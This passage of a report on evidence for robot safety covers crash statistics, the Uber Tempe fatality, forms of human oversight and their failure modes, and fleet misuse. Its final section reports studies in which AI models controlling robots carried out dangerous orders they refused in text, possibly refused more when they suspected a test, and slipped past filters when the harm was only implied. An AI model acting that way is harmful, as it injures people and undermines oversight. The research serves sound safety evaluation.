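Operators rarely know *c* precisely either. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) reports that an operator took remote control to recover from failures of an automated bolting robot and succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. The paper presents this 95% as evidence that recovery is feasible for the operator tested, not as a general figure. That caution is justified because one failure in 20 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about 22%. If the hospital's *c* were 0.78 instead of 0.95, harm would be more than four times as high.

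The value of *c* can also vary with the kind of failure. *Body and Soul* (2026) tested an AI supervisor called Astra on a robot model from Xiaomi. With Astra's help, the robot completed 38% of the scenes it had failed through bad decisions and 48% of those it had failed through bad execution. For execution failures on tasks the robot had never managed alone, it completed only 2 in 10. Astra intervened in nearly all the scenes that stayed unsolved, but the corrective grasp, the retry or the handover then failed. An estimate of *c* should therefore count successful rescues, not just stops. An operator can make this estimate by staging harmless faults without warning the supervisors and counting how many end well.

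### Evidence that arrives before an injury

Because serious injuries are so rare, operators look for leading indicators, more frequent events that may predict them. Interventions are the most obvious candidate. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of time during which someone or something is stopping the robot or the robot is asking for help. It cautions that the rate depends heavily on the threshold for asking. Supervisors also differ in when they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices tended to intervene at clear signs such as a stopped robot, while experts gave the robot more time and acted when they noticed inefficiency or failure. A hospital that replaces new supervisors with experienced ones could therefore see interventions fall even if the robot hasn't changed.

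Waymo used simulation to learn more from each intervention. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving in the Phoenix area with a trained driver at the wheel and 65,000 miles without one. Whenever a driver had taken over, the researchers reran the recorded scene in a simulator with the same version of the software to see what the car would have done. If the car's simulated path crossed someone else's, they also modelled how that person would have braked or swerved.

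More than 99.9% of the takeovers would have led to no contact, so counting takeovers would have greatly exaggerated the danger. Counting only the 18 actual contacts would have understated it, because the simulations added another 29 that drivers had apparently prevented. On these figures, *c* was about 0.6 for contacts of any severity. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive, since the result depends on how the modelled road users react. The method also suits cars better than hospital robots, because the next few seconds of traffic are easier to predict than what a patient will do when a robot drops a tray.

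Near misses are common enough to measure. If the linen robots have 200 in the pilot, the hospital knows their rate to within about 14%. But it doesn't know how many near misses occur for each serious injury. If there are 10,000, the injury rate is one per million hours, and if there are 1,000, it is ten per million. The hospital cannot tell which is right from a pilot without injuries. The ratio can also change. A software update that stops the robots from brushing against trolleys may halve the near misses without fixing a rarer fault that tips a full cart onto someone.

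Deliberate fault tests can provide a lot of evidence quickly because the tester creates the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it. Suppose a dummy steps in front of the linen robot 200 times without contact. By the rule of three, the robot hits someone in at most 1.5% of such encounters. If a person steps out like this once per 1,000 working hours, the limit for this kind of collision is 15 per million hours, a tenth of the limit from the entire pilot. With 3,000 tests and no contact, the limit would be one per million hours. But the result covers only hazards that someone thought to stage, and it is wrong if visitors step out more often than assumed or move differently from the dummy.

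Testers can use simulation to search for hazards nobody has thought of. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its simulated tests near the boundary where a robot succeeds half the time, to map which conditions make it fail. This finds faults efficiently, but the share of these tests that fail is not a failure rate for normal work, because they over-represent hard cases.

A simulator can estimate a failure rate only if it generates situations about as often as they occur in reality. *TeraSim* (2025) tries to do this for traffic. In about 6,000 runs, the open-source driving software Autoware Universe crashed roughly 4 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The software was given perfect information about surrounding objects, so the test left out errors of perception. Without road data for the same software, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the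 software and how much from the simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) takes a sounder approach for robot arms, combining simulated runs with real trials to calculate a confidence interval for real performance. But it estimates average performance, and estimating the rate of rare injuries would still require real cases to check the simulator against.

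Software that predicts failures may offer another early signal. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a detector that predicted 91% of failures, raising an alarm only when the robot both saw something unfamiliar and chose its actions erratically. Good results in simulation may not carry over to hardware. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes detectors for a robot that steers instruments through blood vessels towards the brain. They caught at least 99.3% of simulated failures. On a physical test bed, the predicted risk rose before failures but also often passed the warning threshold during successful runs. A hospital that counted those warnings would overestimate the danger, and its staff might start ignoring them.

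### RAND's calculation for driverless cars

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to prove that they were safe. Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles so, by the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

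Real cars will be involved in some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure a death rate to within 20%. The relative margin of error after *x* deaths is about 1.96/√*x*, so a 20% margin requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. If the cars' death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles would have a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the hundred cars.

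Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries needs only 161 million miles, which was still impractical for a test fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars. They recommended other test methods, pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

### What Waymo's mileage has shown

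RAND's assumption of a hundred-car fleet is out of date. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million for the end of 2025, which implies that more than 100 million of those miles came in the first half of 2026. Evidence that was out of reach before release accumulated within a few years once the cars were carrying paying passengers.

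The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo calculates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death, while its cars had about three, or 95% fewer. Chance can't explain a gap this large. With three crashes observed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the expected number is about 7.8, which is still 87% below the human figure if the benchmark is right.

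The benchmark is the more likely source of error. Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates and weights them by where its cars drive. It raises the human figure for minor and serious injuries combined because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes, but it doesn't do so for serious injuries alone. It doesn't adjust for time of day. It also compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. That is fair for judging the effect on current traffic, but a careful, sober driver would be a stricter comparison.

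The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The IIHS considers the results promising but narrow, and a trade group for insurers still wants data on the frequency, severity, cause and repair cost of claims (Washington, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, 2026).

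Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. At the national rate RAND used, human drivers would have about three fatal injuries in 271 million miles. Even without a death, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation. Waymo's record also includes a fatal crash, which NBC Bay Area reported in early 2025 as the first involving a driverless car. With one death, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09. The death counts regardless of fault, because the human rate also includes deaths that a given driver did nothing to cause.

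Averages across cities also hide how little data some cities have. Waymo (2026) estimated that human drivers in Atlanta would have been in about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over 5.4 million miles. Waymo's cars had none, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result.

Waymo limits the comparison to surface streets because it has driven too few freeway miles. The comparison also includes little driving in snow, because none of Waymo's main cities gets much. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because each version has too few on its own. The totals therefore cover several years of changing software, and Waymo relies on separate tests and a safety case to approve each new release.

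Crash counts leave out some harms. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that a ride can go badly wrong for a passenger without the car hitting anything. A hospital robot could likewise block a corridor during an emergency without touching anyone. The hospital would have to decide in advance to count such events, and it would need to know how often human porters cause them in order to judge the result.

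## How people approve, watch and stop a robot, and what they miss

People who oversee a robot catch only some of its dangerous failures. The share they catch depends on what they can see, how long they have and what they can do in that time, all of which vary with the form of oversight.

| Form of oversight | What the person sees | Time to act | What the person can do | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
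| Step approval | A proposed step, such as "lift the tray" | As long as the robot can safely wait | Approve, refuse or change the step | The person approves a bad step, or a good step goes wrong afterwards |
| Supervision with override | The robot itself or live video of it | Often less than three seconds | Stop the robot or take control | The person looks away or reacts too late |
| Remote help on request | Camera views and a question from the robot's software | Seconds to minutes | Answer, suggest a path or, in some systems, steer | The software sends no request, or the helper gives a wrong answer |
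| Stop button | Danger close by | A second or two | Stop the robot | The button is out of reach, or the stop makes the robot fall |

### Approving each step

Step approval gives people the most time. In GAO's pipeline example, a layer of control software enforces it by holding back each planned step until a person approves it. GAO suggests that policymakers could specify when a robot must have such a layer.

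The main drawback of having a person approve each movement is the number of approvals. If a robot makes 10,000 movements a day and each approval takes five seconds, one person would need almost 14 hours to approve them all. A designer can bundle movements into larger steps, such as "clear the bed", but then the person sees less of what the robot is about to do. The alternative is to give the robot less autonomy when the risk is higher, as with the firefighting robot that waits for a person only on high-risk tasks. If 1% of the movements needed approval, the work would take about eight minutes a day. But the software has to recognise which movements are risky. If it mistakes a hearing aid for rubbish, it will probably treat throwing it away as routine, and nobody will see the step beforehand.

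GAO also describes a simpler arrangement for clearing debris, in which a person selects the object and its destination and the robot does the lifting. This is probably safer than having the person check the software's choice, because people are often poor at checking.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. It leads people to accept wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. An approval screen can easily create the same problem if approving takes one tap and refusing means planning the step by hand.

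People also quickly become less vigilant. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained errors with no obvious sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the agents were not robots. Participants often felt highly confident after missing an error, and seeing the results of the previous round did not correct this.

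Training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than the public. Their training is a plausible reason, but the experiment cannot prove it because cadets differ from other people in many ways. The cadets were also answering a voluntary survey for a small course bonus, not making a real decision about using force.

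Experts doing their own work also seem more resistant to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and not in four, and all four had experts do tasks that matched their jobs. Many of the other studies paid online workers to judge matters they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. A nurse approving a robot's work on her own ward is more like the experts than the online workers, so the most alarming laboratory results probably overstate her bias.

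A reliable robot can make her job harder, though. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A nurse who has approved 2,000 sound steps in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988, the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

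### Watching a robot and taking over

Supervision with override depends on the person noticing a failure as it happens, which people do badly when failures are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that observers become worse at detecting signals as the signals become rarer and the watch grows longer. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* reports a survey of people who supervise driverless taxis on the road, in which 43.8% said they felt bored and tired after an hour.

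Even a supervisor who notices a failure may not understand it. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how automation turns an active controller into a passive supervisor, who then finds it harder to predict what the machine will do. When the machine fails, the supervisor may struggle to find the cause and choose a response. A porter pushing a cart feels a wheel start to stick, but someone watching a robot push it may see only that the cart has swerved.

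Supervisors take time to react. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviewed studies of how quickly people take over from an automated car. Average times in the studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The mean is only a rough guide for robot supervisors, because supervising a robot is different from driving and results from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. A robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels about 1.4 metres in 2.72 seconds, so many arm movements will be over before the supervisor responds.

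A machine's warnings help only if they come early enough. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations that their lane-keeping systems could not handle. One car signalled the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who relied on either warning would almost certainly have reacted too late.

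An intervention can also cause a failure. In the *Body and Soul* experiment, the AI supervisor Astra rescued 37 scenes, but the robot failed 11 others that it had completed alone, and Astra had intervened in all 11. In three, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then held the gripper closed, which made a second attempt impossible. In another, Astra apparently judged that the robot had stalled and told it to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn. Human supervisors may make different mistakes, but an operator should likewise subtract the tasks they cause to fail from the number they rescue.

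### The Uber crash in Tempe

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

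| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, then at later points as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent, but its design leaves the response to the operator |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
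| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer, with the car travelling at 39 miles per hour |

The system tracked Herzberg throughout but never predicted her path correctly. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard when doing so could reduce the force of a crash but not prevent it.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The takeover research supports this, because 5.6 seconds is about twice the average takeover time. But the system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, which is less than half the average takeover time, so an alarm then would have come too late for most people. Uber's design therefore worked only if the operator watched the road continuously.

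Uber had made that less likely. Streetsblog USA (2019) reports that Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one five months before the crash. A new tablet had made the system simpler to monitor, but the NTSB found that removing the second person put more demands on the remaining operator and took away a safeguard. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during automated driving without fully replacing them. Managers could have used a camera facing the operator to check whether their staff were watching the road, but they rarely did.

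There were warnings before the fatal crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents, most of them minor, involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed five contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It described the operator's long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", which Uber could therefore have expected.

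### Helping from a distance

Companies that remove the person from the vehicle usually keep remote helpers. The vehicle drives itself until its software cannot resolve a situation, then sends a helper a question with views of the scene. In letters to US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026), Waymo and Zoox wrote that their helpers give only information or advice, which the vehicle's software can reject. Tesla also permits teleoperation as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10.

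Teleoperation is sensitive to delays in the link. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Motional, signals took 300 milliseconds to reach the helper and 80 to return. With those delays, a robot hand moving at 1 metre per second would travel 38 centimetres between an event and the arrival of the operator's command, even if the operator reacted instantly.

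A helper who gives advice can respond more slowly because the machine's own software avoids collisions in the meantime. Waymo says its cars receive an answer within seconds on average, and that they usually resolve the question before the helper replies. However, this works only if the software detects that it needs help. If a robot misidentifies an object with high confidence, it sends no question, so no helper checks the mistake.

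The helper may also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one such error, in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A helper in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, but nobody was hit.

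Markey's office argues that this casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The objection is sound, because a car can reject a path when its sensors detect an obstacle but is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question its software could not settle alone. The office also asks whether the helper held a US driving licence. The lack of one seems a less likely explanation, since Waymo's helpers without US licences work in the Philippines.

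Every remote system also needs a plan for when the link fails. Aurora says that if no helper responds, its truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Other companies describe similar plans. Markey's office points out that these plans depend on the vehicle being able to reach a safe place without guidance.

A hospital robot that loses its network connection while carrying linen should set down the load, move out of any doorway if its sensors show a clear path, and settle into a stable position. Its collision sensors and local stop button should keep working without the network. When the connection returns, a person should check the area before the robot moves again, because someone may have sat down beside it. Stopping is not always the safest response. A robot supporting a patient has to keep supporting them until someone comes, so the operator needs to choose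 a fallback for each task and test it by disconnecting the robot from the network.

### Stopping a robot without making it fall

Local staff need a way to stop the robot that does not depend on a distant helper. Agility Robotics puts an emergency stop button on the body of its two-legged warehouse robot, Digit, and another on a wireless controller. To use the button on the body, a person has to come close to a moving machine. The wireless button avoids that but relies on a radio link, so a safe design should stop the robot if it loses the controller's signal.

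Engineers call an immediate removal of power a category 0 stop. It suits a fixed arm with brakes, but not a dynamically stable robot. A standing humanoid is roughly an inverted pendulum, with most of its weight high above its feet. If its joints stay stiff but stop correcting its balance, a small lean θ₀ grows approximately as

θ(*t*) = θ₀ cosh(*t*√(*g*/*h*))

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height of the centre of mass. With *h* at 1 metre, a lean of 1° becomes 30° in about 1.3 seconds. If the joints go limp, the robot may crumple even sooner. Someone standing within its height has very little time to move.

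In a category 1 stop, the safety controller orders the robot to stop when someone presses the button, but keeps the motors on while the robot slows down and steadies itself. It cuts the power only when the robot is at rest. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes the power staying on until the robot can stop gently without falling over. For a walking robot, "at rest" has to mean a position it can hold without power, such as a deep crouch.

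A robot that brings itself to a controlled stop keeps moving for a moment after someone presses the button. If it slows steadily from 1 metre per second to rest in one second, it travels another half metre. This kind of stop also depends on working motors and balance software, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop. A designer can limit this risk by having the power cut after a set time even if the robot has not settled, but people still need to stay far enough away that it would not hit them if it fell.

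Digit's safety controller meets a reliability rating called performance level d, which heise gives as a chance of dangerous failure between one in 10 million and one in a million per hour. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year, the stop function could fail dangerously up to twice a year. Such a failure would hurt someone only if it happened when a robot needed to stop. The rating covers only the safety-related parts of the controller, so it does not ensure that the robot will stay upright. In July 2025, Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reported that Digit still had to work within defined zones, and that a standard for dynamically stable robots was years from completion.

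### How many robots one person can supervise

Remote help saves labour only if one person can serve several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the number that one person can operate at once "fan-out" and gave a formula for it:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then spends restoring its performance. If a robot works alone for 57 minutes and then needs three minutes of help, its fan-out, the number of such robots one person can operate, is 57/3 + 1 = 20. Those 20 robots would need 60 minutes of help an hour, leaving the operator no free time.

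The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that robots need help exactly one after another, that the operator switches between them instantly, and that interaction time stays the same as the fleet grows. Olsen and Goodrich warn that the last assumption is false, since a person with more robots has more to remember about each one. The formula also doesn't account for robots getting in one another's way or running out of useful work.

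In practice, requests come at irregular times and form a queue. If they arrive at random and the time needed for each varies widely, a standard approximation for the average wait is

wait = *s* × ρ/(1 − ρ)

where *s* is the average interaction time and ρ is the share of the operator's time that the robots need. With an interaction time of three minutes and one request per robot per hour, the results are as follows.

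| Robots per operator | Share of operator's time needed | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1 minute |
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The table somewhat overstates the waits for large fleets, because a robot that stands still while waiting sends no new requests. Allowing for this, the average wait with 20 robots is about nine minutes. But even three minutes is a long time for a robot to block the door of an operating theatre. The operator should base the ratio on the longest safe wait, and add staff for events that affect many robots at once, such as a network failure. Zoox monitors how busy its helpers are and can make fewer taxis available when the helpers are overloaded.

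Experiments also give lower fan-out than the basic formula. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes earlier work in which people directed simulated robots in a search task, and the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues found that the two most common models overestimated fan-out. They distinguish how long a robot can actually work alone from how long the operator thinks it can. If an operator doesn't trust the robot that can work alone for 57 minutes, and spends three minutes on it after every 12, fan-out falls from 20 to 5. An operator who trusts the robot too much leaves it waiting for help when it gets stuck.

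Waymo had about 70 remote helpers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). If the whole fleet was in use, each car could have received at most 1.4 minutes of help an hour on average. We don't know how much help the cars needed, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their helpers intervene.

Waymo's ratio does not apply to continuous supervision, because its helpers don't watch the cars between requests. Someone who watches ten robots on video, for five seconds each in turn, leaves each one unwatched for 45 seconds at a time. If a tray can slip in half a second, that person will usually see it only after it has fallen.

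### Whether the supervisor is there to take the blame

Some critics argue that a human supervisor is mainly there to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for an automated system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this description. Arizona prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable, according to Smart Cities Dive, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

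Supervisors do prevent harm. In Waymo's early tests around Phoenix, trained drivers apparently prevented more collisions than occurred. An Uber operator also took control of a self-driving car to avoid a head-on collision, although the car then hit a parked vehicle.

The claim is right about some jobs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions for holding a person responsible. The system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. The Tempe operator largely met the second condition, since the NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors, and she had a steering wheel and a brake. She therefore bore some responsibility, but Uber also bore a good deal because it controlled the staffing, the braking and the checks on operators. A person watching ten robots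 on video has almost no influence over a half-second slip, so it would be unfair to blame that person and misleading to call the arrangement a safeguard.

To find out whether attentive people can do the oversight job it has created, an operator can stage faults for several rested, trained people using the same screens and controls. If they usually fail, their work may still count as the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, but the operator should not rely on them to prevent harm.

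### Designs that help people notice

The most reliable improvement is to leave fewer hazards for the supervisor to catch. After the Tempe crash, Uber made Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available during automated driving. Similarly, a separate sensor can slow and stop a robot when someone comes close, without waiting for the supervisor to react. Lower speeds also help. A supervisor who needs 2.72 seconds to respond can stop a robot within one metre only if it is moving at less than about 0.37 metres per second, even if the robot stops instantly on command.

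Uber also put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The NTSB said these measures began to address the problem. Shorter periods of watching should help too, since many taxi supervisors felt tired after an hour. Aurora's remote helpers work 12-hour shifts, and Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours in the seat. Those hours may be tolerable for people who answer occasional requests, but they would be far too long for continuous watching.

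Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) shows that people rely less on a machine's advice when they have to decide before seeing it. For step approval, a nurse could tap the items that should stay on the bed before the screen shows the robot's plan, and the software could flag any difference. This takes longer, so it makes sense only for steps where a mistake would be serious. Explanations are less dependable. They can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A picture with the hearing aid outlined in red is easier to check than a paragraph about the robot's reasoning.

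Refusing a step should take no more effort than approving it. Staged faults could keep approvers alert, but the results of *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that one drill a month would do little, because the extra care that followed a fault had mostly disappeared after one correct task. Managers should judge supervisors by the faults they catch, because supervisors' confidence is a poor guide to their performance.

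Automatic warnings could direct a supervisor's attention to the right robot at the right moment, but there is still little evidence that they do. *EgoOddball* (2026) tested whether video could improve the prediction of robot failures and found a small gain within fixed configurations, but did not confirm a useful warning of when a failure begins. It recommends measuring how much warning time remains after processing and delivery, and reporting false alarms as well. If a supervisor reacts as fast as the average driver, an alarm that arrives three seconds before a tray falls leaves about 0.3 seconds to save it.

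## Monitoring fleets and catching misuse

A supervisor who watches for slips and falls may see nothing wrong when someone misuses a robot, because the robot can carry out a harmful order smoothly. To catch misuse, the operator needs other evidence, such as who gave the order, where the robot went and who received its camera images.

### Four kinds of misuse

An authorised user might give a robot a forbidden task. A nurse who directs a hospital's linen robot might tell it to hold down a restless patient, perhaps without knowing that the hospital forbids this.

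An insider deliberately abuses the access their job gives them. For example, a technician might use a maintenance account to send a robot into a medicine store at night, then delete the record.

Researchers have shown that outsiders can also manipulate some commercial robots and take them over remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, calls this a "robotics insider threat" because the robot is already inside the building and people there trust it.

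Covert surveillance may involve no unusual movement. A robot can deliver linen as normal while someone copies its video and sound. That person could be an outsider, an employee or someone at the robot's manufacturer.

### Vetting customers and checking who gives orders

A seller can check who a buyer is and what the robot is for, and make the buyer accept terms that forbid, for example, fitting a weapon. This stops some openly unsuitable buyers and gives the seller grounds to withdraw support later. It does little about stolen or resold robots, or about a dishonest technician at a respectable hospital. Vetting may also shut out small customers with unusual but legitimate plans. Enforcing the terms by monitoring how customers use their robots creates a surveillance risk, and when the customer is a government, the terms can lead to disputes over military use.

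Inside the hospital, each operator should have a personal account that permits only what the job requires. A nurse could order linen but not change the robot's speed limit, and a technician could run diagnostics but not send the robot to a ward. Personal accounts keep out former staff and casual meddlers, and they tie each order to a name. They can't distinguish a good order from a bad one sent by the same account, and they fail if staff share passwords. They can also lock out someone who urgently needs to move a robot away from a patient's bed, so stopping the robot or pushing it aside should never require a login.

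Flaws in the software can let an attacker bypass these checks. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports figures from a new public database of flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Of the 1,134 flaws assessed, attackers could exploit 79% over a network or from nearby, without touching the machine. Only about half of the 255 flaws specific to robots had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. These figures don't measure the likelihood of an attack, but before buying, a hospital could reasonably ask how quickly a maker has fixed past flaws.

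### Whether robots refuse dangerous instructions

A robot that refused harmful orders would stop some misuse by people with valid accounts. Leading chatbots refuse many such requests in text, but in recent tests most of this caution disappeared when the same AI models controlled a robot.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five dangerous tasks, including stabbing a baby doll and putting a can of compressed air on a burner. Only the way the models took part varied. The table gives the results for text and for a simulated two-armed robot.

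| What the model did | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Answered a user who asked for instructions in text | 73% |
| Wrote a plan in text after being told it controlled a robot | 84% |
| Wrote code to move the robot | 25% |
| Watched camera images and directed the grippers | 19% |
| Did the same with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| Watched camera images and set the joint angles | 19% |

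On a real robot, the six models that directed the grippers refused 18% of 612 trials. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, refused none, although it had refused every request in text. Three models that set joint angles did better, refusing 41% of 252 trials.

Even with the information that the can held compressed air, the models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 text samples but in none of the trials where they directed the grippers, so missing information doesn't explain the gap. On the real robot, the models complied in 174 burner trials without mentioning pressure, explosion or flammability. Only 12 of their 214 safety refusals came after the task had begun, which suggests that they check for danger at the start and rarely do so again.

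The study has only five tasks, each with one wording, and a doll is an imperfect substitute for a child. Models refused the doll task before moving 69 times, and 35 of those refusals were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant, so models might refuse more often with a real child. But Sun and colleagues warn that models may refuse more when they suspect a test. If so, refusals would be even rarer in ordinary use.

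Many harmful orders sound harmless. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models in 91 simulated household scenes where following the order would cause harm. Some orders stated the danger, but others were as ordinary as "close the microwave" when a cat was in the door's path. When the researchers asked only whether the orders were risky, ten of the twelve models identified more than 87% of them as risky. When the twelve models controlled the robot, they refused in 27% of episodes, caused harm in 37% and failed for other reasons in the rest.

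The models did worst on poisoning. When told to put a closed medicine bottle or cleaning product next to food or within reach of a baby or kitten, they refused 7% of the time and caused harm in 61% of episodes. This is worrying for hospitals, where moving medicine is routine and a bottle in the wrong place can look tidy. Adding one instruction, a reminder that the people and animals were living beings, raised refusals across all tasks from 27% to 37% and cut harm from 37% to 30%, which is a useful gain, though most of the harm remained.

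Vision-language-action models can't refuse in words, but they can stay still. Only one of the eight models that Chang and colleagues tested ever did so, in 4% of the dangerous episodes, and it completed none of the safe tasks. The others caused fairly little harm, mainly because they were clumsy. After extra training on harmless demonstrations, the model π0.5 caused harm in 35% of episodes, up from 19%.

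*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern using matched pairs of tasks that need nearly identical movements, such as pushing an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. Training four models only on the safe tasks also made them better at the dangerous ones. A low harm rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the robot's success rate on similar safe tasks.

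### Filters that screen orders

Since these models can't refuse, developers can place a separate filter in front of them. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested π0.5 by adding harmful reasons to ordinary kitchen tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. π0.5 completed the task at least 95% of the time, whether the reason was harmful or harmless.

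Three filters built for chatbots caught 92% to 98% of the orders that stated the harm outright. They caught at most 6% of those that only implied it, although human readers recognised the intent in 82% of cases. Stricter settings caught more, but to stop even half of the implied requests, most filters had to flag about one harmless order in ten. No filter can detect a reason that the user leaves out, but the exact rates may not carry over to a hospital because the experiment used one simulated kitchen and five tasks.

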